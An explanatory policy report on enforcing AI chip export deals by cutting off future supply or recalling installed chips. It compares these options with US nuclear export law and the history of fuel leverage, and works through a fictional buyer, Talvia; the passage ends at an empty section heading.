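# Can a supplier enforce an AI chip deal? Termination, recall and supply cut-offs compared with nuclear fuel

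## What would it mean to terminate an AI chip deal or recall the chips?

AI chips, also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and GB300, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. American firms design most of the best ones, so the US government has a large say in which countries get them and on what terms. A government that lets such chips go abroad may want a penalty ready in case the buyer breaks the terms. US law on civil nuclear trade provides for two penalties that could serve as models. The supplier can terminate the deal and make no further deliveries, or it can recall the goods and demand back what it has already delivered. A buyer of AI chips may find one of these threats more believable than the other.

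### How AI chips reach a foreign buyer

A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs an AI chip, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) fabricates it, usually in Taiwan. A server maker then mounts several chips in one machine with networking and cooling, and the buyer puts the machines in a data centre. The data centre's operator decides who can log in, but may not own the chips. Many of the final users are tenants, who own no chips and rent computing time over the internet. A dispute over a chip deal can therefore involve two governments, an exporter, an owner, an operator and a tenant, and the tenant may be the only one who has done anything wrong.

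The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls and uses performance thresholds to define which chips they cover. Whether a covered chip needs an export licence depends on where it is going and, increasingly, on what the buyer will do with it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that licences are required for the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and to data centres anywhere that rent out computing on a large scale to companies from embargoed countries. Some operators can avoid individual licences by joining a scheme for "validated end-users", which CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes as advance approval in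 return for strict compliance measures.

US controls still apply after the first sale. A buyer may need a new licence to send a chip to a third country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. Another rule extends US controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. For advanced chips, this rule applies whatever the destination, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

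A licence can carry conditions. Pillsbury, another law firm, gives examples from one recent licensing policy: confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use and, if the buyer rents out computing power, checks that the buyer meets requirements for preventing unauthorised access. The exporter must pass the conditions on to the buyer and the end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a licence obtained with false statements is void from the day of issue.

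### What the nuclear law provides

Before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to a country, the US government must conclude an agreement with that country under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The section lists nine things that the agreement must contain. The fourth, in Section 123a(4), is a right of return. Under it, the United States may demand back any nuclear materials and equipment it has transferred, and any "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) produced with them, if the buyer detonates a nuclear explosive device or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

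The United States may ask for the goods back but does not have to, and so far it has not asked. The requirement to include this right does not apply to agreements with the recognised nuclear-weapon states or to certain military agreements. The president can also exempt an agreement from it, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement before it takes effect.

Section 129 of the same act separately covers ending supply. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), lists the events after which the United States must stop nuclear exports. It includes many more events than the two in Section 123a(4).

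| What the buyer's government does | Must the US end exports? (Section 129) | May the US demand the goods back? (minimum under Section 123a(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Detonates a nuclear explosive device | Yes | Yes |
| Terminates or abrogates IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Materially violates its IAEA safeguards agreement | Yes | No |
| Carries on work of direct significance for making a bomb, without enough progress towards stopping | Yes | No |
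| Materially violates its cooperation agreement with the US | Yes | No |
| Helps a state without nuclear weapons to get them | Yes | No |
| Supplies such a state with technology for separating plutonium from spent fuel, outside an international agreement that the US has joined | Yes | No |

The right-hand column shows the minimum, since negotiators can write a wider right of return into a particular agreement. Still, Congress made the loss of future supply the standard response to a serious breach and kept recall for the two events that come closest to an open break with the non-proliferation system. The president can waive the cut-off in the middle column after finding that it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then has 60 days of session to overrule the waiver.

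Two more of the nine requirements are relevant to termination. Safeguards on delivered goods must continue for as long as the buyer has the goods, even if one side ends the agreement, so a buyer cannot end inspections of its reactor by withdrawing. To keep receiving supplies, a buyer without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, including work that does not involve American goods.

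A Section 123 agreement also does not commit the United States to deliver anything. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, it authorises trade, but each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation. The United States can therefore slow or stop supply by delaying or refusing individual licences, without terminating the agreement.

### What chip controls provide, and what they lack

The power to end future supply of AI chips is broader and much less formal than its nuclear counterpart. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any export licence, in whole or in part, without notice and even if there has been no breach. A rule change made clear that the bureau can also revoke a licence to prevent a transaction in which the United States has come to have an interest, including a foreign policy interest (Bureau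 of Industry and Security, 2011). These rules have no fixed list of triggering events like the one in Section 129. The threat is therefore easy to carry out, but even a buyer who keeps every promise has no firm assurance that supply will continue.

No US chip rule, published licence condition or published agreement appears to give the United States a right to demand the return of chips that a buyer has already installed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can order a carrier to bring back a shipment in transit, or to unload it and place it in custody, but this power does not cover chips that have already arrived. The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* sets out the bureau's general powers, which include revoking licences and issuing temporary denial orders that bar a named party from taking part in US exports for a time. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*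 (BIS, 2026) summarises the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, which range from import restrictions to tighter licensing and all concern future trade. An unpublished recall clause could exist, most likely in individual licences, which BIS does not publish, or in the recent chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The gap may be partly due to the form of the deal. In a Section 123 agreement, the buyer's government accepts the right of return. By contrast, the US government grants a chip licence to an exporter, and the buyer's government is usually not a party to it. By Kerr and Nikitin's count, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand all have Section 123 agreements in force, so each has accepted that the United States may in some circumstances demand its reactor fuel and equipment back. All four are also on the list of countries that now need chip licences,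 but none is known to have accepted a similar right for chips.

A recall clause for chips would also raise a drafting problem. The nuclear clause covers both the goods and what the buyer has made with them. For chips, the equivalent of those products would be the AI models the buyer has trained on them. Unlike plutonium, a model is a file, so the buyer can hand over one copy and keep another.

Suppliers could avoid recalls by not selling the chips, an approach Congress has considered. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) discusses the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill's framework for trusted American companies would let allies use the most powerful processors as a service while the processors stay American-owned. The owner would not have to demand the chips back from a foreign buyer,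 but would still need access to the building that houses them.

A supplier must also notice a breach before it can punish it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and to detect chips leaking through third countries, but that the controls don't provide either ability. Nuclear exporters have IAEA inspectors for this, but chip exporters have no equivalent.

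### Proposals for a nuclear-style chip agreement

Several writers have drawn on nuclear history for AI chips, but none appears to have published a proposal modelled on Section 123. The closest is the "Secure Chips Agreement" of Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 treaty under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. States that verifiably commit to safe and secure chip practices, and then comply, could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. States outside the agreement would have restricted access. Because both the reward and the penalty apply to future purchases, the scheme resembles termination rather than recall.

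*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The speech is a precedent for the overall bargain more than for any particular penalty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a stricter draft treaty that would let members transfer AI chips only when a central body authorises and tracks the transfer. It sets a presumption of denial for states outside the treaty and draws on the example of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that restrict nuclear trade. These rules, too, work by controlling chips that have not yet been delivered.

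### Five tests of a credible threat

A penalty deters a buyer only if the buyer believes the supplier can and will impose it. The threat's credibility is the strength of that belief. Suppose a fictional country, Talvia, has bought 100,000 AI chips under US licences. The chips are running in data centres near its capital, and Talvia expects another 60,000 over the next two years. The licences required the Talvian operator to promise not to rent computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The United States then learns that such a company has been using a quarter of the installed chips for six months.

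The supplier can recall the chips only with Talvia's help or by force, because somebody has to enter the data centres, take out the servers and ship them abroad, and Talvia's police control the road. The supplier can end supply without Talvia's help, because that only requires BIS to revoke some licences and the exporter to stop shipping.

Leverage here means the harm to the buyer that it cannot make good elsewhere. In a recall, Talvia would lose all 100,000 chips and everything that runs on them. A cut-off would leave those chips running but deny Talvia the 60,000 it does not yet have. If another country will sell it chips nearly as good, the loss shrinks to the difference in quality and price, plus the delay.

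The timing of the damage can matter as much as its size. If the next delivery to Talvia is due in nine months, a cut-off today does no direct damage until then, and the embargoed tenant may finish training its model in the meantime. A successful recall would stop the tenant within days.

A penalty also hurts the supplier. At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, the undelivered 60,000 are worth $2.4 billion to American sellers, who would probably complain. Other customers may start to worry about their own orders. Sometimes the government also has money at stake. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for payments to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). The more a penalty hurts the supplier, the more likely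 Talvia is to think that the United States is bluffing.

The last test is whether the supplier can undo the penalty once the buyer complies. If Talvia evicts the tenant and opens its access records to inspectors, BIS can issue new licences and deliveries can resume with whatever chips are then on sale. Chips that had gone back to the United States would have to be shipped again and would be months older when they arrived. Talvia has little reason to evict the tenant if it expects the penalty to stay whatever it does. But if the penalty is easy to lift, Talvia may hope to wait it out instead of complying.

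## What leverage did control of nuclear fuel give a supplier?

Most power reactors need new fuel every one to two years. By withholding fuel, a supplier can therefore eventually shut down a reactor the buyer already owns, without sending anyone to the site. The strength of the threat depends on how long the buyer can manage without new fuel and whether anyone else will sell it fuel that fits. In the early 1970s, a US ally that lost American fuel had almost no other supplier, but within about a decade it had several.

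### From the mine to the reactor

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily and keeps a reactor running. Light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and make up most of the world's fleet, need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. Miners extract the ore, and a mill concentrates it into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges (older plants pushed it through membranes) until one stream contains enough uranium-235. A fabricator then presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks them in metal tubes and fastens the tubes into a fuel assembly about four metres long.

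Uranium is a commodity until it is fabricated into fuel assemblies. A reactor in Spain can run on Kazakh uranium that a French plant converted and a Dutch plant enriched. But an assembly has to match one type of reactor in shape, effect on coolant flow and nuclear behaviour, and the national safety regulator has to approve it. A buyer may depend on a supplier for enrichment, for assemblies or for both. American leverage in the 1970s came mainly from enrichment, while Russia's leverage over its reactor customers today comes largely from assemblies.

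To refuel a reactor, the operator shuts it down for a few weeks, replaces roughly a third of the fuel assemblies and rearranges the rest. Many operators have to import the new assemblies. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 12 countries that made fuel for light-water reactors, against 31 with working nuclear power programmes. A country can build its own enrichment plant, but the same plant could make uranium for bombs, so the attempt brings suspicion and pressure, as Miller points out.

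### A cut-off at a one-gigawatt reactor

Suppose that Talvia, the fictional chip buyer, also has a one-gigawatt light-water reactor and buys all its fuel from one foreign supplier. In round numbers typical of such reactors, the core holds 75 tonnes of uranium, and the operator replaces 25 tonnes once a year. Making those 25 tonnes takes about 200 tonnes of natural uranium. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, it generates 1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for roughly two million European homes.

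If the supplier stops all deliveries, the remaining running time depends on when the operator last refuelled.

| When the supplier stops deliveries | Running time with no spare fuel | Running time with one reload in store |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a refuelling | About 12 months | About 24 months |
| Halfway between refuellings | About 6 months | About 18 months |
| Just before a refuelling | Almost none | About 12 months |

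The operator can add perhaps a month or two by letting the power fall gradually at the end. Reactors that refuel every 18 months or two years have longer to run on average, and each spare reload lasts them longer.

Once the reactor stops, Talvia has to replace its electricity. If gas-fired plants can do so at $70 per megawatt-hour, replacing a full year's output costs about $550 million, or $1.5 million a day. Talvia saves perhaps $50 million to $100 million by not buying the reload, so its net loss is $450 million to $500 million a year. This loss depends heavily on the price of gas. Replacement power costs about $315 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour and about $950 million at $120. If Talvia has no spare power stations and no neighbours to import from, it may face blackouts, which usually cost far more than the electricity.

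The supplier loses only the sale of the reload. A cut-off can therefore cost the buyer several times as much as it costs the supplier, which makes the threat easier to believe. But Talvia can protect itself fairly cheaply. One spare reload fits in a single storage building, ties up $50 million to $100 million and gives Talvia another year to negotiate or find a new supplier. Enough gas to generate the same electricity would take up far more space. The threat is strongest against a buyer who has no spare fuel and no alternative supplier.

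### How the United States gained and lost its hold on enrichment

American officials saw that fuel exports could bring influence. According to Miller, members of the National Security Council staff argued in 1957 that US pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. In the early 1960s the United States kept enriched uranium cheap, partly so that other countries would choose reactors that needed it.

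Sweden was one of the countries that made this choice. Its government had planned reactors that would produce electricity and, as a by-product, plutonium for bombs. They would have run on natural uranium and used heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water and so makes enrichment unnecessary. By 1963 Swedish nuclear officials had concluded that light-water reactors with enriched fuel made more financial sense. The United States would supply the fuel and carry out inspections. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason, though not the only one, why Sweden never built a bomb.

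Buyers of enriched uranium once had very little choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) describes the US Atomic Energy Commission and its successors as the only suppliers in the non-communist world until European commercial plants started up in the late 1970s. A buyer outside the Soviet bloc could in principle turn to Moscow, which signed its first enrichment contract with France in 1971, but for a US ally such as South Korea or Taiwan this was hardly possible politically.

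The United States gave customers reasons to buy elsewhere. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. In 1978 Congress began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear work, and applied the rule to existing customers too. By then two European groups were building enrichment capacity, Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, and the French-led Eurodif.

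The US share of world enrichment capacity had fallen to 7% by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. The only plant still operating in the country belonged to Urenco. In the early 2020s Russia had roughly 45% of world capacity, Urenco about 30% including its American plant, and France and China most of the rest. Shares of actual sales differ somewhat. Tzeng, who studied declassified records of US pressure on Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s, concludes that American leverage from nuclear technology, finance and fuel has shrunk significantly since then.

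Stockpiles weakened every supplier's leverage. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium and sold the product to the United States as reactor fuel, with the last deliveries in 2013. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the industry expected enrichment capacity to stay well above demand until at least 2020. A buyer who lost one enricher in those years could probably have found another with spare capacity, unless other governments joined the cut-off.

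Some buyers avoided enrichment. Canada's CANDU reactor uses heavy water and runs on natural uranium, which many countries mine. France's early reactors used graphite and natural uranium for similar reasons, and produced both electricity and plutonium for its weapons. Such reactors remove the need for enrichment, the stage of the fuel cycle that the United States controlled, though the buyer may still need foreign heavy water or parts.

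India's American-built Tarapur reactors lost their US fuel supply after India refused the safeguards that Congress required in 1978. France took over the supply under a 1982 arrangement, and the reactors kept running.

### South Korea and the French reprocessing plant

In 1975 South Korea was building its first power reactor, Kori-1, and wanted American finance for a second, Kori-2. It was also buying a pilot reprocessing plant from France. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into bombs.

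*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) recounts how President Park Chung Hee sought nuclear weapons after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. By late 1974 US officials had reports that Park wanted bombs by 1977. They estimated that South Korea could produce one by 1980.

The Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, helped make South Korea dependent on American suppliers. According to the Multinational Monitor (1982), the US Secretary of State had the embassy warn Seoul in July 1969 that if a non-American company won the contract for the first nuclear plant, the bank did not intend to put an equivalent amount into other projects. Westinghouse, an American company, won the contract. Six years later the bank was considering a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees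 for a second reactor, Kori-2, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

Washington decided to use the loan for South Korea's Kori-2 reactor as leverage. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott (1975) proposed to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the embassy warn Seoul that reprocessing could jeopardise the loan. South Korea would have no economic need to reprocess for several years, so they thought its officials, including those who wanted weapons, would probably postpone the reprocessing plant to protect the reactors. Lodal and Elliott were more pessimistic about the longer term, because the reasons for wanting a bomb would remain.

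The United States could also have used fuel as leverage, because the first American shipment for Kori-1 still needed an export licence. According to a State Department cable, the pending licence decision had led Congress to ask what control the United States had over Korean reprocessing of American fuel. But in a planning memorandum in the National Security Archive collection, officials ruled out breaking existing contracts, such as those to fuel Kori-1 and Kori-2. They intended instead to withhold finance for the next reactor.

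In September 1975 South Korea's acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, rejected the US demand, saying the plant was for research. The next month, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador, who had just argued that the plant was too small to matter, conceded that Seoul might have to cancel the plant if Washington insisted.

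The other suppliers did not weaken the threat. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a CANDU reactor, shared the American concerns and held back its sale. France did not object to a cancellation as long as its company, Saint-Gobain, got its money back, which Lodal and Elliott put at roughly $4 million. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report discussed in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*.

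Historians disagree about how much the threat to nuclear supply contributed. Miller calls it a potent factor but also gives a key role to threats to US military protection and aid. Hersman and Peters write in *Nuclear U-Turns* (2006) that Kissinger's pressure included a threat to withdraw all American forces, and that Seoul gave way with its fuel supplies, the US nuclear umbrella and the whole alliance at stake. The planning memorandum, however, excluded threats to the security relationship. Even when no American official made such a threat, a government with about 40,000 US troops on its soil would have had the possible loss of US protection in mind. Probably no one can separate the influence of that possibility from that of the threat to nuclear supply.

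On 20 January 1975, Canada told Seoul that it would reconsider its reactor sale unless South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Korean ministers recommended ratification three days later, and Park approved it on 7 March. Several scholars have credited the ratification to a congressional resolution that called for a delay in the Kori-2 loan, but Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, found little evidence for this in South Korean, Canadian and American archives. The resolution reached the Senate committee on the same day that Park approved ratification.

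If Jang is right, a threat to a future reactor sale did work, but it came from Canada. South Korea was also using Canada to depend less on the United States, since Jang notes that with heavy-water reactors it would have needed less American enriched uranium. Ratification did not end the weapons effort. Negotiations with France went on for most of another year, and Hersman and Peters report small enrichment and plutonium experiments until 1982. The government closed its weapons-related institutes that year, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020).

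### Taiwan and the research reactor

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons effort in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. The Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was at the centre of the effort and ran a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same type that had made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Declassified documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that American officials confronted Taiwan in three successive years.

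In September 1976, after evidence emerged that the institute was secretly trying to obtain reprocessing technology, Taiwan promised to stop all such work. Within months US officials learned that it was in touch with a Dutch company about the same technology. Early in 1977 an inspector found an exit port at the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. US officials then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, end all work that could lead to bomb material and transfer its plutonium to the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted in April. In 1978 a US team raised new suspicions, about uranium enrichment. Chiang gave another assurance but complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

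Hersman and Peters write that Washington had threatened to cut off all fuel supplies. At the time, Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly oil, and was building American light-water reactors to reduce its dependence. In May 1977, just after Chiang gave way, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official was in Washington to discuss licensing the first of these reactors.

The most direct evidence that fuel influenced the decision is a single second-hand account of a 1977 meeting, which Miller quotes from a master's thesis. Most of the officials present reportedly said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. As in South Korea, the officials were worried about reactors that had not yet started up.

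Other accounts put more weight on Taiwan's reliance on American protection. Burr attributes American influence to the United States' role as Taiwan's "strategic protector", which allowed it, among other things, to send in inspection teams. Hersman and Peters likewise say that Taiwan gave in because it needed protection against mainland China, and note that Washington hinted at a freeze on arms sales. There was also opposition within Taiwan. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, credits the physicist Ta-you Wu with persuading President Chiang Kai-shek to reject the defence ministry's 1967 plan for producing plutonium.

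Historians also differ over how far the work had gone. Hersman and Peters state that Taiwan had separated 30 kilograms of plutonium by 1978. Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any a decade later, when American officials found a new hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material).

That discovery followed the disappearance of the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, in January 1988. The CIA had recruited agents inside the institute, and Burr treats the colonel's disappearance as evidence of this. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and permanently close the research reactor. Taiwan had six power reactors in operation by then, so losing fuel would have hurt more than in 1977, but that prospect had not prevented the new work. American pressure ended particular projects, which US officials could not have found without spies and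 inspectors, but it did not end Taiwan's interest.

South Korea and Taiwan were also unusually easy to pressure, as Miller concedes, because both relied on the United States for their defence. The wider record is much less encouraging for suppliers. Of 17 weapons programmes that Miller examined from 1954 onwards, nine were in countries with nuclear power reactors in operation or under construction. Four of those nine produced a bomb, as did three of the other eight. With so few cases the difference means little, but there is no sign that reliance on a civil nuclear industry usually stopped a programme. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not halted those already under way. If so, the fuel threat may have worked mainly on countries that never started a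 programme, where its effect is hard to measure.

### Russian fuel assemblies and the slow search for a substitute

Russia is now the supplier whose customers worry most about a cut-off. Soviet-designed VVER reactors, the main type in Ukraine and much of eastern Europe, are light-water reactors that use hexagonal fuel assemblies. Most Western designs use square ones, so a Western fabricator cannot supply its usual assemblies to a VVER. For years VVER operators could buy enriched uranium from several countries, but Russia was their only established source of finished fuel.

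Developing a second source of VVER fuel took decades. Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*, trace the effort to the 1990s, when Westinghouse began experimenting with the fuel. Westinghouse and its partners supplied a Finnish plant between 2001 and 2007, and Westinghouse supplied the Czech plant at Temelín for a time, but both customers returned to Russian fuel. Ukraine loaded its first trial assemblies in 2005 and received a larger order in 2009.

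Testing takes up much of this time. The operator places a few new assemblies among the old ones and monitors them through several years of use before the regulator allows full reloads. In 2012 some Westinghouse assemblies in Ukraine were damaged, and the company had to redesign them. According to Helmeci and Goldman, Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel in 2020, 15 years after the first trial. Ukraine's two smaller reactors, of the VVER-440 type, took longer and received their first Westinghouse fuel only in 2023.

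The VVER-440 fuel was late partly for commercial reasons. Westinghouse had shelved its design after losing two bids to supply the Finnish plant in 2007, and work resumed in 2015 with €2 million from the European Union. An alternative supplier needs orders or a subsidy to stay in business while the usual supplier is reliable. Buyers who choose the cheapest fuel each year will tend to lose that alternative, and they may not realise they need it until a crisis.

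Operators in Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic reached agreements with Westinghouse in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Slovakia followed in 2023. Hungary chose the French company Framatome in 2024. Framatome began developing its own VVER fuel only in 2018, and Helmeci and Goldman warn that it may have to rely on licensed Russian technology and a joint factory with a Russian company to meet its contracts. This would move production to western Europe but leave buyers dependent on Russia.

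Helmeci and Goldman estimate that the move away from Russian fuel will cost Russia about $433 million a year. That is small compared with Russia's oil and gas income. On the assumptions used for Talvia, it is also less than the owner of one idle gigawatt-scale reactor would pay for replacement power. Even so, Russia does not appear to have cut off fuel to any of its European Union customers since 2022. One likely reason is that it also sells reactors. More than half of the 25 VVERs due to start up before 2030 are outside Russia, and their buyers would notice if Russia stopped supplying an earlier customer.

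The United States has become a dependent buyer too. In 2023 Russia provided about a quarter of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024, but allowed waivers until January 2028 to give operators time to find other suppliers.

A buyer that restarts an idle plant can also depend on the plant's original vendors. In the debate over restarting Taiwan's reactors, the anti-nuclear campaigner Tsui Shu-hsin told the Taipei Times (2026) that Taiwan still relies on foreign suppliers for every stage of the fuel cycle, and that American vendors supply the components, control systems and technicians as well as the fuel.

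China may be the next supplier to have this leverage. Its Hualong One reactor already operates in Pakistan, and Chinese companies are offering it elsewhere. Helmeci and Goldman want the United States and its allies to start designing compatible fuel now and keep the ability to make small amounts. They consider full-scale production for every new Russian and Chinese reactor too expensive.

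## Could installed chips be physically taken back?

The nearest precedent for recalling AI chips is the right of return in US nuclear agreements, which the United States appears never to have used. One reason is that it has had little cause to. Since Congress made the clause compulsory in 1978, no country bound by one seems to have exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, but neither had a Section 123 agreement then in force. Nobody therefore knows how a buyer would respond to a demand for return, although the practical difficulties are fairly clear.

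### Taking back reactor fuel

Suppose Talvia, the fictional buyer, has run its one-gigawatt reactor for ten years. It has received 75 tonnes of uranium in the first core and 25 tonnes in each of ten reloads, for a total of 325 tonnes in about 700 fuel assemblies. Used assemblies are radioactive enough to kill an unshielded person within minutes and give off heat for years, so the operator normally keeps them under water for several years before moving them. They travel in shielded casks that weigh more than 100 tonnes when loaded and hold perhaps 24 assemblies each, so Talvia's fuel would fill about 30 casks. Unused fuel is much easier to move, and a supplier could plausibly recover a spare reload within weeks if Talvia agreed.

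The right of return also covers equipment, but nobody can realistically ship a reactor back to its supplier. The steel pressure vessel weighs several hundred tonnes, is radioactive after years of operation, and sits inside a thick concrete building.

Even if the United States demanded the fuel back, it could struggle to accept it. The country has no permanent repository for used power-reactor fuel, and Kerr and Nikitin note that Congress must review any arrangement to store foreign spent fuel there. The 2006 law that opened the way to nuclear trade with India applies this review specifically to spent fuel from Indian power reactors.

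The agreement with India shows how a buyer can use negotiations to weaken a supplier's right to take goods back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011), either government can end the agreement on one year's notice, and must demand any return before that year is up. The government making the demand must first consult the other and give special weight to keeping the reactors running. It must also pay the fair market value of the goods and the costs of removing them before anything leaves the country. The two governments have to agree on the amount, so India could delay a return by disputing it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation* notes that no other Section 123 agreement limits the timing in this way, and that the year's notice gives India time to find other suppliers.

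### Returns that the host wanted

The United States has taken back a good deal of fuel from research reactors, which are small reactors used for experiments and making medical isotopes. Many ran on highly enriched uranium that could also be used in a bomb. In 1996 the US Energy Department offered to accept up to about 22,700 used fuel elements from 41 countries over 13 years. Fox News, citing the US nuclear security agency, reported that Romania and Argentina were among the countries that returned fuel. In 2010 Chile gave up its last highly enriched uranium, about 18 kilograms.

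The hosts had good reasons to agree. They got rid of waste they had nowhere to keep long term, and the United States paid poorer countries' shipping costs. The amounts were also small. The 22,700 elements contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and other heavy metal in total, less than one annual reload for Talvia's reactor.

Russia's willingness to take back spent fuel makes its nuclear exports particularly attractive, according to IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute.

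In 1977, Taiwan promised to transfer its plutonium to the United States. This came closer to a forced return, but American officials still needed Taiwan's cooperation to collect the material.

### Moving 35,000 GB300s

In November 2025 the US government approved chip exports to two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The figure measures computing power, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), so a buyer might receive a different number of another chip.

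Even the name GB300 is ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a circuit board that combines one general-purpose processor with two graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI computation. But people also use it loosely for a single GPU. The approval could therefore cover either 35,000 or 70,000 GPUs.

Buyers usually install these GPUs in the GB300 NVL72, a rack about 2.3 metres tall that holds 72 of them. Lenovo lists its version as having 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs, and six or eight power shelves. HPE says its version weighs about 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) when full of coolant. NVIDIA also makes a separate server with eight GPUs that weighs up to 208 kilograms in its packaging.

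| What the buyer received | Units to move | Approximate total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks | 487 racks | 730 tonnes |
| 70,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks | 973 racks | 1,460 tonnes |
| 35,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers | 4,375 servers | 910 tonnes, packed |

By the lowest count, a recall team would have to remove 487 racks. It would first check the serial number of every tray against the exporter's records. The operator would then stop the work running on the machines and copy or erase the data. Technicians would switch off the power, unplug the network cables and disconnect the coolant hoses.

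The technicians would drain each rack, refill it with pressurised nitrogen and crate it, because any water left inside could freeze and crack the metal plates that cool the chips. Lenovo also ships the racks filled with nitrogen, which lets them tolerate temperatures down to −40°C. With water inside, the lower limit is 5°C. The team would count everything again before sealing the crates and taking them to an airport.

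If a five-person crew can prepare two racks a day, 20 crews would finish in about 12 working days. A large cargo aircraft carries roughly 100 tonnes, so eight to ten flights would be enough. The team could also leave the cabinets behind and take only the 8,750 compute trays, which weigh 254 tonnes in total. Each tray weighs 29 kilograms and can be lifted by two people.

Taking back the chips would be far easier than moving Talvia's spent fuel. The chips are not radioactive and do not have to cool for years, and the United States could easily find a warehouse for them. The job might take a month if the host helped, but otherwise the team could not enter the data centre, and customs officers could stop the crates at the airport.

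Chips are easy to move, which also helps a buyer who wants to hide them. Spent fuel is heavy, radioactive and already recorded by the IAEA, but a few people with a van could remove dozens of compute trays overnight. Running them elsewhere is harder. Lenovo says one rack uses 135 kilowatts, so 487 racks need about 66 megawatts, plus liquid cooling. A government could probably hide some of the chips and keep using them, but it would struggle to do so with all of them unless it had another large data centre ready.

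### Who owns the chips

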